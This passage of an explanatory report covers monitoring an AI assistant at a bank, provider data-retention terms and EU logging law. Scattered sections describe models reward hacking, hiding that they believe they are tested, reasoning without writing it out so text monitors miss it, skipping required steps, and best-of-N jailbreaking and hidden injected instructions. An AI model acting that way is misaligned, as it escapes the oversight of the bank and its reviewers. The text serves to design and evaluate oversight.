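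On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates were measured against that model's judgement, so they don't reflect harm that both missed.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the server has already processed the conversation and cached the result. In the arrears run, a separate model would have had to read the 160,000 tokens of borrowers' data again, and the bank would have sent the records to one more recipient. But self-assessment checks for harmful requests, and the analyst's question was harmless. The bank would instead have to ask whether the assistant had fetched more than it needed. A model that misinterpreted the task may make the same mistake when it assesses its own work.

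Omissions are harder to spot than forbidden actions. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), which Shah and Kathrotia cite, found that the agent skipped required steps more often than it took forbidden actions in a test of coding safety. Off-the-shelf models caught at most 49% of the problems. At the bank, the assistant might save its report without first deleting the borrowers' records from the Python workspace, and the trace would contain no bad step for the reader to notice.

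A model that reads web pages or staff notes may also come across instructions hidden in them. Shah and Kathrotia describe one solution, in which the model extracts a few facts and a fixed rule makes the decision. At the bank, a model could read only the analyst's question and label it "totals by type of loan". A rule would then compare that label with the columns in each query. This would have blocked the request for names before it reached the database, without showing the checking model any borrower's data.

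### Monitors that read internal activity

The checks described so far examine what the assistant did or wrote. A newer kind examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task.

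Another method translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but the researchers found that they became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

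Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses partly on monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. As models improve, they may do more of their thinking without writing it out, so monitors that read only text may catch less. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

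In the arrears run, such a monitor might help show whether the model had registered that the analyst wanted only totals. A customer normally receives text and not activations, so the bank could use a monitor only if it ran the model on its own machines or the model company offered the monitor as a service. Even then, the bank should treat the monitor's output like the model's written reasoning, as a lead to check against the tool calls.

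### How many alerts are right

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Suppose 5 of the bank's 10,000 daily runs are harmful, and a check detects 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will produce about 4.5 true alerts and 100 false ones, so only about 4% of its alerts will be right. In general:

share of alerts that are right = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

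Here h is the share of runs that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of flagged runs that are harmful much more than improving detection would. If the check caught all five harmful runs, the share would rise only to 4.8%. If it kept its 90% detection rate but cut its false alarm rate to 0.1%, the share would rise to 31%.

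The bank can also raise h by checking the runs most likely to be harmful. In the table, the bank is assumed to pick 1,000 runs for close monitoring, including four of the five harmful ones.

| | All 10,000 runs | The 1,000 closely monitored | The other 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| True alerts | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| False alerts | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 4% | 27% | 1% |
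| Review time, at ten minutes an alert | 17 hours | 2.3 hours | 15 hours |

Closely monitoring only 1,000 runs makes the alerts far more useful, but it leaves the fifth harmful run unchecked. Extending the check to the other 9,000 would take 15 hours of review a day for a 90% chance of catching it. The extra review would not be worthwhile if the harm were a misleading chart, but it might be if the harm were a leak of customers' data. Fixed rules use so few resources that the bank should apply them to every run regardless.

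Another option is to have a language model check the alerts before reviewers see them. If it read the 104 alerts from the full 10,000 runs, kept 90% of the true ones and dismissed 90% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 14 alerts, of which four would be right. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but in practice both may well misclassify the same runs.

If the five approval rules from the replay study performed at the bank as they did on AgentDojo, they would produce about 2,900 alerts a day, of which three or four would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking. Harm is so rare at the bank that even using the rules for review looks optimistic, since the reviews would occupy more than 60 people.

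All of these calculations depend on d, which the bank can't observe directly because nobody knows about the harmful runs that every check missed. The bank can estimate d by planting known faults in test runs, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a check caught 18 of 20 planted faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

### What happens after an alert

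The bank needs to decide in advance what each alert will do, because a run can finish before anyone has discussed it.

| Response | Example at the bank | Who decides | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | More queries than usual | The harness, by rule | None |
| Ask for approval | A query for names when the task needs totals | The analyst or the data's owner | Waits at that step |
| Restrict tools | Personal data and web access in the same run | The harness, by rule | Continues without the web tool |
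| Pause | A web request that contains a borrower's name | The harness pauses; a reviewer decides whether to resume | Waits, with its files and messages saved |
| Stop | Repeated attempts to get around a refusal | The harness or a reviewer | Ends, and the harness withholds the output |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action when it describes how the company monitors its staff's use of Claude. A false alarm does more harm when it blocks an action. If the bank is unsure how accurate a check is, it can have the check record alerts for a few weeks, and let it hold up runs only once enough of those alerts have proved correct.

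The mildest response that prevents the harm is usually best. In the arrears run, the harness could refuse the query and tell the assistant that the task allows only totals. The assistant could then write a narrower query, and the analyst would still get an answer. Stopping works well enough for a read-only assistant, but one that changes records may leave a change half finished, so the harness should wait for a safe point between steps before stopping it.

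The analyst can reasonably confirm that a question needs named borrowers, since analysts are already allowed to read those files. Sending the names outside the bank should require approval from a second person, who has no deadline that depends on the answer. Switching the assistant off for everyone is a bigger decision, so a named manager should make it, with a deputy covering nights and holidays.

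Each decision needs its own log entry, linked to the run. With a purpose check in place, the entry for the arrears query might look like this:

| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Alert | 3117, for run 58213, step 9 |
| Check | Purpose check, version 6: names requested for a question about totals |
| Automatic action | Query held at 10:42:07 |
| Evidence shown to the reviewer | Analyst's question, query text, columns requested |
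| Decision | Refused by the data owner's deputy at 10:49:30; totals are enough |
| What followed | Assistant queried totals; run finished at 10:53 |
| Later verdict | Correct alert |

People tend to skip the last field because the problem is over by then. Without it, the bank can't calculate what share of a check's alerts are correct, so it can't tell which checks to fix or drop. AEGIS, the tool that Shah and Kathrotia cite, also holds high-risk calls for a person's approval and writes each decision to a signed, hash-chained log.

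### Reviewers' workload and delay

Human review is the most flexible check, because a reviewer can phone the analyst, ask why the names were necessary and weigh facts that aren't in the trace. It is also the slowest. If each alert took ten minutes and the bank employed two reviewers, they would finish 96 of the day's 104 alerts in eight hours and leave eight for the next morning.

Three reviewers could keep up on average, but alerts arrive in bunches. If alerts come at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about six minutes before a reviewer opens an alert, or about one minute with four reviewers. The review itself takes ten minutes, so with three reviewers an analyst whose run is on hold would wait about 16 minutes in total. That delay is tolerable for a handful of risky steps, but it would make the assistant useless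 if it happened at every query.

The bank also has to decide what the harness does if nobody answers an alert. It should refuse a request to send data out after a set time, because a lack of response doesn't count as approval. It can let a query that reads only totals continue and leave the alert for later.

False alerts also wear reviewers down. When 96% of alerts are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one without reading it will be right 96% of the time, and their record will look excellent. The bank can test for this by adding a few runs with known faults to the queue each week and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers miss most of these runs, the bank should reduce false alerts before hiring more reviewers.

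## What model companies keep about their customers' use

An investigator who finds a gap in the bank's log may not be able to fill it from the model company's records. The company received every prompt in the arrears run, including the 4,000 borrowers' records, but it keeps data mainly to catch customers who misuse its models. It therefore keeps only part of the run, and may keep that for only a few weeks.

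### Two records of the same run

| Part of the arrears run | The bank can record it | The model company receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's question | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst's identity | Yes | Only if the application includes it |
| Request for borrowers' names | Yes | Yes, because the model wrote it |
| The 4,000 records | Yes | Yes, in the next request and every later one |
| Analyst's permissions and the rule that allowed the query | Yes | No |
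| Database's own access log | Yes | No |
| Files and connections opened by the Python code | Yes | Only if it runs the workspace |
| Recipients of the report | Yes | No |

If ten more tool calls follow the query, the borrowers' records go out 11 times, because each request repeats the conversation so far.

The company that holds the copy may not be the one that made the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says Anthropic processes the data for customers of its own API, the interface through which applications reach its models. Amazon processes it for Claude models on its Bedrock service, and Google does for the Claude models it manages. Microsoft says OpenAI can't see prompts sent to the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. The bank therefore needs to know which company's servers answer its requests before it can ask for a record.

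### How long business data lasts

The table gives the standard terms for business and API use. The figures for Anthropic come from the company's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and the others come from the documentation of OpenAI, Google (for both its cloud platform and its separate developer API) and Microsoft.

| Service | Date of terms | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged content | Human access |
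|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Undated | Deleted within 30 days | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag (stated for its most capable models) |
| OpenAI API | November 2026 | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it | Special terms can exclude it |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | November 2026 | No abuse log unless flagged | Prompts for up to 90 days | Authorised employees |
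| Google's Gemini developer API | Undated | 55 days | No separate period given | Authorised staff, if a project repeatedly looks suspicious |
| Microsoft Foundry | October 2025 | Automated review stores nothing | A sample, for no stated period | Authorised employees, based in the European Economic Area for models deployed there |

Suppose a borrower complains on 10 December about the run of 14 October. Anthropic and OpenAI would normally have deleted their abuse-monitoring copies by 13 November, and Google would have deleted those from its developer API by 8 December. Google Cloud would probably never have logged the prompts, because a question about loan arrears doesn't look like abuse. By default, it also exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging.

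Anthropic's pages differ slightly on how long it keeps API conversations. In November 2026 it described them as not retained by default, except for its most capable models, but in its general business terms it promises to delete them within 30 days. When the bank assesses privacy risk, it should assume that a copy may exist for 30 days. It should plan investigations on the assumption that no copy exists.

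Microsoft's retention period is harder to establish. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on the company's forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that a 30-day limit had disappeared from Microsoft's privacy page. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, replied that the limit was still 30 days. A forum answer from February 2025 is weak support for a bank's data protection records, so the bank should have the limit written into its contract.

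Applications that staff use directly follow other rules. Anthropic keeps conversations in Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations, until someone deletes them, unless the organisation sets its own period. For consumer accounts, Anthropic removes deleted chats from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to its undated *How long do you store my data?* If an analyst pasted a borrower's file into a personal account, the bank could not see or delete the chat.

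### What zero retention leaves behind

Under zero data retention, a model company does not store a customer's prompts and answers after replying. Customers usually need the company's approval for this, and the company may still keep some data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that label harmful content. As of November 2026, it could also keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years despite such an agreement.

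The zero-retention agreement does not cover some features. If the loans assistant ran its Python code in Anthropic's hosted workspace, Anthropic could keep the workspace's data for up to 30 days. It would keep data from requests processed in batches for 29 days, and uploaded files until the bank deleted them or they expired. Anthropic's API does not block these features for zero-retention customers, although it rejects most ineligible features for customers under its arrangement for US health data. A developer at the bank could therefore switch on hosted Python and start leaving borrowers' records with Anthropic without seeing an error. Running the code on the bank's own machines avoids this.

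OpenAI can hold two copies of customer content, one in its abuse log and one in what it calls application state, which is data that a feature stores in order to work. Its Responses API, one of the interfaces for building assistants, stores responses for at least 30 days by default. An option called Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes customer content from the abuse log but leaves the copy in application state. Another option, zero retention, turns off both copies for eligible features. Under either option, OpenAI still keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

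An EU bank may need one of these options anyway, because in November 2026 OpenAI required customers to have approved abuse monitoring controls before they could store data in Europe. Storing data there added 10% to the price of eligible models released since 5 March 2026, and account data and usage statistics could still leave the region.

Google leaves more of the work of limiting data storage to the customer. As of October 2026, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* told customers to turn off a disk cache that could hold data derived from their prompts for up to 24 hours. Customers who let a model use Google Search could not stop Google from storing the queries for up to three days, and for Google Maps it stored prompts and answers for 30 days. On the developer API, Google keeps search data for 30 days. If the loans assistant used Google Search to look up interest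 rates, Google would store data from the search even if the bank had turned off all the storage it could.

Microsoft's version is called modified abuse monitoring. It ends the storage of prompts for human review, but automated review may continue. Approved customers can verify the change by checking that the ContentLogging setting is "false". In a July 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft acknowledged that detection may be less accurate without human review.

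### When companies insist on closer monitoring

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its Covered Models, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six in November: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable, which is generally available, and of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. A customer with a zero-retention agreement can allow retention in one workspace and leave the others unchanged, but on Microsoft's platform the customer needs a separate subscription to do this.

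Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A classifier that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it may miss the pattern. Anthropic says its staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. It says a small group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as a safety flag, and that a log the reviewers cannot alter records every access.

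Other companies have their own triggers. The table shows OpenAI's and Google's terms as of November 2026 and Microsoft's as of October 2025.

| Company | Trigger | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Written notice that a model no longer qualifies for the customer's zero-retention or modified-monitoring terms | OpenAI keeps encrypted logs, which its staff may not review unless the law requires it |
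| OpenAI | The same notice, where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks | OpenAI may keep flagged content and have people read it |
| Google Cloud | Use of Claude Fable or Mythos, or of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra or Luna | Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, without the customer's own encryption keys |
| Google Cloud | Use of recent Claude Opus or Sonnet models in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | The same |
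| Google Cloud | Use of Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment |
| Microsoft | Signs of severe or recurring abuse under modified monitoring | Microsoft may limit access or ask the customer to accept human review |

The cybersecurity programme is the clearest case of monitoring that depends on how a model is used. A bank that used Claude Opus on Google Cloud to summarise arrears would not be subject to the stricter terms, but its security team would be if it enabled the same model for the programme. Some providers offer exemptions for approved projects.

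Anthropic and Google also give conflicting accounts of who receives the data. Anthropic says data retained on Google Cloud stays there. Google says Claude Fable 5 customers must allow their prompts and responses to be shared with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. One of the two pages may be out of date, or they may describe different stages of the process. The bank should get a written answer on which companies will hold borrowers' records before it sends any.

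These triggers are mostly unrelated to the bank's own monitoring levels. The bank sets its levels by exposure and data sensitivity, while the model companies mostly consider how dangerous a model could be if misused. If the loans assistant ran on Fable 5.2, Anthropic would keep its conversations for 30 days even when it handled only arrears totals. The customer-facing version might run on an older model with zero retention, even though the bank puts it at Level 4. A classifier built to detect cyberattacks isn't designed to flag a query that fetches too many names.

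### Monitoring data in the customer's own storage

Mandatory retention was a problem for banks and other regulated firms, so OpenAI and Anthropic both separated the storage of conversations from their analysis. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and opened a public beta in November.

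Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design that it discussed with more than 100 customers, including a group whose members are security chiefs at the largest US banks. It works as follows:

1. The customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials.
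3. If they find a suspicious pattern, the alert goes to the customer.
4. The customer's staff investigate it, with no need for Anthropic employees to read the conversations.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. The cloud provider runs the analysis on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments. The customer pays for the storage. While Anthropic phases in the system, it lets some eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, but it can withdraw that permission.

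When OpenAI's system raises an alert, OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argued that zero retention moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer. In August, Gogia saw this as a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic's new system also moves that burden to the customer.

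This arrangement is better for the bank than leaving borrowers' records with a model company, because the bank's own trained staff decide who may read them. The bank also ends up storing complete conversations, which need the same protection as any other log of customer data. Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so the bank can't yet judge how much safety the arrangement provides.

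### The New York Times preservation order

A retention period can also change because of a lawsuit that doesn't involve the customer. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other news publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers for copied text. They argued that users who had got around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats, so OpenAI's normal deletions could destroy the most useful evidence.

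On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase. In June OpenAI told customers that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order later that month.

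OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that Wang approved on 9 October. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

The parties then disputed what OpenAI had to hand over. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI replied that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant ones. Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. The judges reasoned that even conversations without copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, since they show what people normally use ChatGPT for. They considered the privacy risk acceptable because the sample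 was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a court order restricted who could see it.

The publishers had a good argument for a random sample. If OpenAI had chosen the conversations with its own search terms, the publishers could not have measured how often copying occurred or checked what the search had missed. But a conversation in which the user describes an illness, an employer and a home town is not anonymous just because names and account numbers have been removed. Preserving everything also went much further than producing a sample, and it affected millions of people who had no part or say in the case.

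If the bank had used OpenAI's API on standard terms, the 2025 order would have covered its prompts. OpenAI could have kept borrowers' records for months when the bank expected them to be deleted within 30 days. With zero retention, OpenAI would have had no such log to preserve. The extra copies wouldn't have helped the bank's own investigators, because OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could access them.

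### What the bank has to log itself

The model company never reliably receives the analyst's identity and permissions, the purpose of the run, the policy decisions, the database's access log or the list of the report's recipients, so no one else will record them if the bank doesn't.

The model company receives the prompts, tool arguments and answers, but the bank can't rely on getting them back. The company may have deleted them, never stored them, or moved them into a restricted abuse log. Aggregate analysis, such as Anthropic's Clio system for studying broad patterns of use, can't be used to reconstruct a single run. The bank should therefore save the text it expects to need when its application sends or receives it, and keep that text for as long as the law and its own purposes justify.

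The bank needs to take particular care to record work done on the model company's servers, because the response that reports a hosted web search may be its only chance to save the results. In November 2026, Anthropic was testing a way to export OpenTelemetry spans to a service the customer chooses, where the customer's own retention rules apply.

The bank may need these records to defend itself. Microsoft advises customers under modified monitoring to be ready to answer abuse notices so that they don't lose service. OpenAI expects zero-retention customers to investigate alerts using information in their own systems. If a classifier wrongly flagged the bank's fraud research as fraud, the bank would have to show what its assistant had been doing, and the model company might have only the alert's category.

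Each run's opening entry should also record the service that answered, the workspace, the retention setting and any hosted features enabled. Switching from an older Claude model to Fable 5.2 can increase retention from zero to 30 days, and using hosted Python can do the same for part of a run. With those fields, the bank can tell a borrower which company received their records in October and how long it was allowed to keep them. The log should also include the model company's identifier for each request, so that if the bank finds a problem within the 30 days, it can ask the company to preserve the right records before they are deleted.

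## Laws that require logs and laws that limit them

A bank may break a record-keeping law if it records too little of the arrears run, or the GDPR if it records too much. Most logging rules require a record of events, while most of the privacy risk comes from the payload, so the two kinds of law conflict less than they seem to.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants.

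| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if there is a risk |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
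| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release |

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12*, gives three purposes for the logs:

- identifying situations that could make the system a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or could change it substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

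The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Those systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record.

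Logging only start and end times would not be enough for an assistant, because the times would not reveal a risky query. Records of its tool calls, versions and refused requests would serve all three purposes much better. But none of the purposes obviously requires a second copy of 4,000 borrowers' files. The draft logging standards may narrow what counts as acceptable logging.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

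Suppose the bank bought a high-risk assistant from a software firm that also hosted it. The firm might hold the records of each run, while the bank held the database's access log. Each would have to keep only the logs under its own control. The provider's instructions must, where relevant, explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret logs, so the bank should read that part before signing a contract.

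Articles 19 and 26 do not require a model company to keep any logs if it is neither the provider nor the deployer. A bank that relied on the model company's copy, which is kept for 30 days, would be five months short of the six-month minimum.

The retention period must suit the system's intended purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* also includes an exception where other EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law. A more natural reading of this exception is that a bank keeps the events for six months and the GDPR limits how much personal data those entries contain. The bank could instead read it as permission to delete personal data sooner, but the GDPR sets no fixed periods, so it is hard to see how it could displace the six-month minimum for a whole log. Courts have had little occasion to settle this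 because the duties don't apply yet.

Banks must keep the logs as part of the documentation they hold under financial services law, which may mean keeping them for longer. A bank that deploys a high-risk system fulfils the general monitoring duty in Article 26(5) by following that law's governance rules.

The concession is narrower for a bank that is the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, shows that financial governance rules can replace most of the required quality management system, but not risk management, post-market monitoring or the reporting of serious incidents.

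The same text requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. This documentation describes the system, its testing and its changes, so the rule does not require providers to keep records of every run for that long.

Storage costs should not influence the bank's decision much. At 230 megabytes a day, six months of action and result records without payloads would take about 42 gigabytes. If the bank also kept the payload of every result, it would store 400,000 copies of customer records a day, or about 73 million over the same period.

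### Monitoring and reporting incidents

Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them as well as store their logs for six months. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

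The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the definition could cover a credit assistant's disclosure of one borrower's payment history to another. A bank would need to review its logs more than twice a year to catch such a disclosure promptly.

Article 72 gives the wider monitoring task to the provider, which must look for signs that the system needs correcting and may get some of its data from deployers. A software firm could ask a bank that uses its system for error rates and descriptions of incidents without receiving borrowers' files. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, includes Commission guidance on post-market monitoring, and that guidance may clarify how much data providers need.

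### When the duties start

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

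The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the new dates beside the text of the logging rule. The Omnibus changed when Articles 12 and 19 apply but not their wording, so a bank that had already designed its logs around those articles has no reason to redesign them.

Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market or in service before their start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period. An assistant may not benefit for long, because its provider may replace the language model several times a year, and the Act does not settle whether a new model alone counts as a significant design change.

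### Is the loans assistant high-risk?

Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. It does not list explaining why arrears rose across a portfolio. This holds even though the assistant can access 4,000 borrowers' incomes, because the category depends on the system's purpose, not the sensitivity of its data.

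| What the bank uses the assistant for | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining arrears by type of loan | No | It assesses no individual |
| Looking for patterns in 4,000 borrowers' records | No, if the output stays at group level | The records are personal, but the conclusion is about the portfolio |
| Choosing which borrowers to phone with an offer of help | Unclear | It predicts individuals' difficulties, but may not affect their access to credit |
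| Scoring borrowers to decide who can borrow more | Yes | It evaluates individuals' creditworthiness |
| Looking for forged payslips | No, under this heading | The Act exempts the detection of financial fraud |

Article 6(3) also exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work within an Annex III use. A tool that sorted loan applications by branch might qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes using someone's data to predict their economic situation. An assistant that summarised an applicant's finances and commented on the risk would therefore have trouble qualifying, even if a loan officer made the final decision.

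The provider defines the system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If these describe a tool for portfolio analysis, one analyst's question about one borrower probably doesn't make the whole system a credit-assessment tool. A bank that knew dozens of analysts were asking about individual borrowers would find it harder to rely on the original description.

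### How a change of use brings in the duties

Suppose that in March 2028 a lending manager asks for another column in the arrears report, showing each borrower's chance of missing a payment, and the bank then refuses further credit to the riskiest tenth. The bank is now using the assistant to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, although the database, the model and the Python tool have not changed.

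If the bank built the assistant, it is already the provider and now has a provider's duties for a high-risk system. If it bought the assistant from a firm that sold it only for portfolio analysis, Article 25 makes the bank the provider, because the bank changed the intended purpose and so made the system high-risk. The bank would need technical documentation, a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and suitable logging before it put the assistant into service for the new use.

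As a deployer, it would also have to monitor the assistant, keep the logs, tell borrowers that it was using a high-risk system in decisions about them, and assess the effect on their fundamental rights.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore could not safely avoid the restriction by having a manager approve every refusal without thinking.

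The bank could notice the change early from the purpose field in the log. If it permits only categories such as "portfolio totals", it can refuse a request for individual scores or send it to the compliance department. It can also count runs whose output contains one row per borrower. Without these checks, the bank might discover the new use only after months of decisions, and it can't go back and record events it never logged.

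The loans assistant is already subject to logging rules in its original use, although the AI Act's logging duties may never apply to it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks since January 2025, covers the security of their computer systems. Its detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, require banks to decide which events to log, match the level of detail to the purpose, protect logs from tampering and detect failures in logging. Banks set the retention period themselves, but must consider their security needs and the reason for recording each event.

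### What the GDPR still requires

Article 2(7) of the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, apart from specific exceptions. One exception concerns bias detection, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extended the legal basis for certain processing for that purpose. This exception does not give the bank general permission to store customer data in its logs.

The GDPR may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the Omnibus as one part of a package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. The Commission proposed its GDPR amendments in a separate regulation, so the AI Omnibus did not enact them. One amendment would narrow the definition of personal data for organisations that cannot realistically identify the people concerned, which could affect logs that use coded identifiers. The bank has to follow the existing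 text unless the Parliament and the Council adopt that regulation and it takes effect.

Every part of the log that contains personal data needs a lawful basis, and one basis rarely covers everything.

| Part of the log | Likely lawful basis | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Events that EU or national law requires | Legal obligation | Covers only what the law requires |
| Queries and code, kept to investigate errors | Legitimate interests | The bank must weigh its need against the effect on borrowers and staff |
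| Full results of every run | Legitimate interests, if any | Hard to show that the bank needs them all |
| Reasoning that guesses at a borrower's illness | One of the above, plus a special condition for health data | The bank may have no condition that fits |

Consent is a poor alternative because borrowers do not know the assistant exists, and analysts cannot freely refuse a system their employer requires them to use.

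Purpose limitation means collecting data for stated purposes and not using it in ways that conflict with them. The bank could state that it keeps query text to investigate complaints, errors and unauthorised access. "Security and operations" would be too vague to guide anyone. In a passage quoted by the compliance software firm NAVEX, the UK's ICO recommends setting a purpose for each stage of an agent's development and use, which lets an organisation see the scope of each activity and provide evidence that it complies.

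Under minimisation, each field must be necessary for its purpose. Checking the report's arithmetic, for example, requires the borrowers' figures but probably not their names. Storage limitation applies the same test over time, so a field that the bank was justified in keeping in October may no longer be justified the following June. The possibility that a field might be needed one day does not satisfy either principle, because it would justify keeping everything forever.

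The bank must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the processing and its risks, before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Capturing financial records in full while systematically monitoring staff would very likely require an assessment. It should cover the log as well as the assistant. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's information when they carry out the assessment.

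### What a borrower can ask to see

A person's right to a copy of their data extends to logs. In the leading case, an employee and customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data in 2013, and asked who had done so, when and why. In June 2023 the Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of their access. He was not entitled to the names of staff who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively and the bank took the staff's own rights into account.

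If one of the 4,000 borrowers asked the same question, the bank would have to look for the arrears run. A log that recorded "4,000 rows, 6 columns" would not show which borrowers the rows described. Running the query again in December might return different people, because some borrowers would have caught up with their payments.

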